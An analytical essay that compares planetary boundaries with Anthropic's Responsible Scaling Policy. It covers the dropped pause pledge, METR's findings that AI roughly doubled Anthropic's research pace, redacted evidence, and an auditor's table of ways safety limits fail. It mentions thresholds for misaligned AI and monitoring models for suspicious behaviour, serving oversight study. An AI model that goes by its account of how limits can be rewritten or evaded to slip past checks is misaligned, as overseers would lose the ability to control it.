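People have now crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, according to *Planetary Health Check 2026*, a companion by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Globaïa to the institute's yearly assessment. The Field Company's *Planetary Boundaries Explained* gives the earlier counts as three in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. Ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because two of the nine processes had no numerical limit in 2009 and scientists have since changed several control variables.

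The carbon dioxide boundary is easier to follow, since it has stayed at 350 parts per million (ppm). Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* puts the 2025 concentration at 423 ppm, which is 73% of the way through the zone of uncertainty between 350 and 450, up from 47% in 2013. If the concentration keeps rising at that pace, about 2.2 ppm a year, it will pass 450 ppm in the late 2030s.

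The international goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C is also close to failing. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the second half of the nineteenth century, which made it the first calendar year above 1.5°C. Scientists usually judge the goal by an average over about 20 years, so one year doesn't settle whether it has failed. But such an average lags behind current warming. If the planet warms by a steady 0.25°C a decade, the average of the past 20 years equals the temperature of 10 years ago. When that average reaches 1.5°C, actual warming will already be about 1.75°C.

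Except under the ozone treaty, crossing a boundary did not itself trigger any action, because no government had committed to a specific response at 350 ppm or at ten extinctions per million species. Many governments did use the 1.5°C goal to set dates for reaching net-zero emissions, but the Paris Agreement has no penalty for a country that misses its own target.

These limits have therefore done little to restrain people, but they are still useful as measurements. Scientists have kept the carbon dioxide boundary at 350 ppm, so it is clear how far the world has exceeded it. If they had raised the boundary to 425 ppm as the concentration rose, the world would still appear to be safe.

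### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Unlike the planetary boundaries, early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to act. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

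Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced the promise with two lists of measures. Anthropic plans to take the measures on the first list whatever its competitors do. It recommends the stricter measures on the second to the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also began to publish a risk report every three to six months, setting out its evidence, its safeguards and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. These changes moved the company from a fixed limit towards a judgement about harm, but that judgement is mostly qualitative, and Anthropic has not stated a risk tolerance to compare it with.

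Anthropic said thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had been slow to act, and one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. The research institute RAND, for example, considers it "currently not possible" to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

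Competition was the other main reason. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

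Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes some who now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless, and others who expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

Ambiguous tests are a weak reason for dropping the promise. When Anthropic faced ambiguous results in May 2025, it added safeguards as a precaution, and it could have applied the same rule to a pause. Competition is a better reason, because a pause by one company might achieve little. But the promise was valuable largely because it didn't depend on what competitors did. Anthropic withdrew it before anyone could see whether the company would keep it when doing so would hurt its business.

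Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also listed cyberattacks as a danger still under investigation, with no threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic thus dropped cyberattacks from the list without settling whether they needed a threshold, in the same year that one of its models first completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

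The other missing part is a threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Its models were getting close to this threshold when version 3.0 came out two weeks later, and the current policy has only a much higher threshold for research. Anthropic still does one thing the old threshold required, which is to explain in writing how it has dealt with the risk of misaligned models.

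Other companies have loosened their rules too. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main categories of danger. That year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added clauses that take competitors into account.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

A company that relies on written arguments needs outsiders to check them. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI taking over research, and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one such mistake would move the result by 5 percentage points. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. The review was worthwhile anyway, because the same weak method could have given false reassurance about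 a later model.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied test results for models that Anthropic had not released. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

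Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The speed-up on this index depends on which models analysts include and where they split the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that adding the newest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* gives two estimates from Anthropic that start the faster trend at different points.

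| How the speed-up is measured | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| An earlier estimate without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's estimate, faster trend starting at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
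| Anthropic's estimate, faster trend starting at Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |

The 4.28 rests on only about two months of progress, so it deserves little weight. But even the better estimates fall on both sides of 2, the threshold in Anthropic's policy. People could therefore defend whichever conclusion they wanted, using 1.4 to argue that the threshold hasn't been reached or 2.8 to argue that it has.

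METR had other evidence, but readers can't judge it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

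The evaluators could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

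METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible as a best guess. But in May 2025 the company had acted because it couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous. By that standard, it would have treated the research threshold as met in August.

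### A threshold met in advance

Under the July policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research. "Twice" means two years' progress in one. If models' effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April the company clarified that it meant AI progress, and said that the clarification didn't significantly change the policy.

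*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that the two readings, doubled productivity and doubled progress, are far apart. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so methods may have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates that labour must speed up 10 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but if they are even roughly right, the company would have passed a threshold for doubled productivity long before one for doubled progress.

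On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

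*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive filings. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Misleading investors can have serious legal consequences, which may be one reason the filings were franker than the August report.

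Acting on a forecast is sensible because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, much as a 20-year average shows the warming of a decade ago. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted early or late. If METR's suspicion about July is right, the decision came almost four months after the limit was crossed, which at twice the old speed is enough time for nearly eight months of progress at the old rate.

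Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under its policy, the company plans to do ambitious research on security, record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports that outsiders review. The security projects had already started by April. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website two days later. At the end of the month, Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait, which the policy had not required.

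The policy still contains one promise to delay. Anthropic will hold back a model that meets the research threshold until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This evidence will be hard to get because competitors, like Anthropic, have reason to hide how fast they are progressing so that rivals don't catch up.

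### Signs of failure and how to find them

An auditor who wants to know whether a limit is failing needs different records for each method.

| Method | Sign of failure | Record or audit that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The company rewrites a definition as its models get close | All past versions of the policy, with new models judged by the old wording as well |
| Fixed limit | A threshold stays undefined | A public list of missing thresholds, with a deadline for each |
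| Fixed limit | The tests are saturated | Each model's share of tasks solved, and the highest ability the test can measure |
| Fixed limit | The margin is used up | A log of when each model reached the action level and when its safeguards began to work |
| Calculation | Analysts adjust the inputs until the answer fits | Inputs and methods that the company gives an auditor before it knows the result |
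| Calculation | The baseline rises with each release | A running total of the risk added since a fixed date |
| Calculation | Outsiders can't see the evidence | A statement from an auditor with full access about which conclusions depend on hidden evidence |

A new definition may be an improvement, so the auditor has to check whether it changed a verdict. Suppose Heron's developer, whose limit is 60 tasks, starts counting only tasks that the model solves at its first attempt. Heron's score falls from 64 to 57, and the company may now release it, although the model is the same. If the company published both scores, everybody could see that the new definition had changed the verdict, and the company would have to defend it. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes with marked-up copies of most versions, which makes the changes easy to find but doesn't show which models they affected.

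Missing definitions are harder to notice because there is nothing to compare. Anthropic's higher safety levels were still largely undefined when it replaced them with new thresholds in 2026. If each definition had been due by a fixed date, the delay would at least have been a visible breach.

Tests can become too easy for new models within a year or two. CORE-Bench measures whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, which was about as long as its tests could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem has continued with newer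 models. Saturation can also hide an acceleration in progress, because a model with only 4 tasks left to solve can't raise its score by more than 4, however much it improves.

A company can use up its margin without changing the limit. After its first year under the 2023 policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the promised sixfold buffer. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. If Heron's developer did the same, then at the original rate of 15 points a year its model could gain 7.5 points between tests instead of 3.75. At 30 points a year it could gain 15, more than the entire original margin, so unless the company also lowered its action level, the model could pass the limit before the next test.

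When a limit depends on a calculation, the most important thing to check is whether the estimate changed after analysts compared it with the limit. Suppose Heron's analysts had first estimated an expected harm of $28 million, then lowered it to $18 million after seeing that it exceeded the company's tolerance. They might have had a good reason, but nobody could judge it without a dated record of both estimates. The choice of method needs a dated record too, because METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

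Anthropic's research threshold is partly protected against a rising baseline, because the company must compare its current pace with its fastest pace over at least three model generations without much help from AI. But someone has to decide when AI's help became significant. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. In the estimate with a break at Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it. If the company decided it could have reached 20 points a year without AI's help, the speed-up would fall from 1.86 times to 1.44 times, and progress would have to reach 40 points a year to count as doubled. An auditor should therefore ask for the baseline's dates as well as its value.

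Hidden evidence is the most serious sign because it can conceal all the others. An audit's terms show how much it can reveal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it didn't remove anything. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Under Anthropic's policy, full external reviewers get a nearly unredacted risk report and must say publicly whether the redactions matter to any disagreement.

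These terms are improving, but Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, with the approval of a trust that helps oversee the company. METR notes that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full assessment. This would work better for the most sensitive evidence, because officials could examine Anthropic's forecasts without passing them to its competitors, and Anthropic couldn't deny them access for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.
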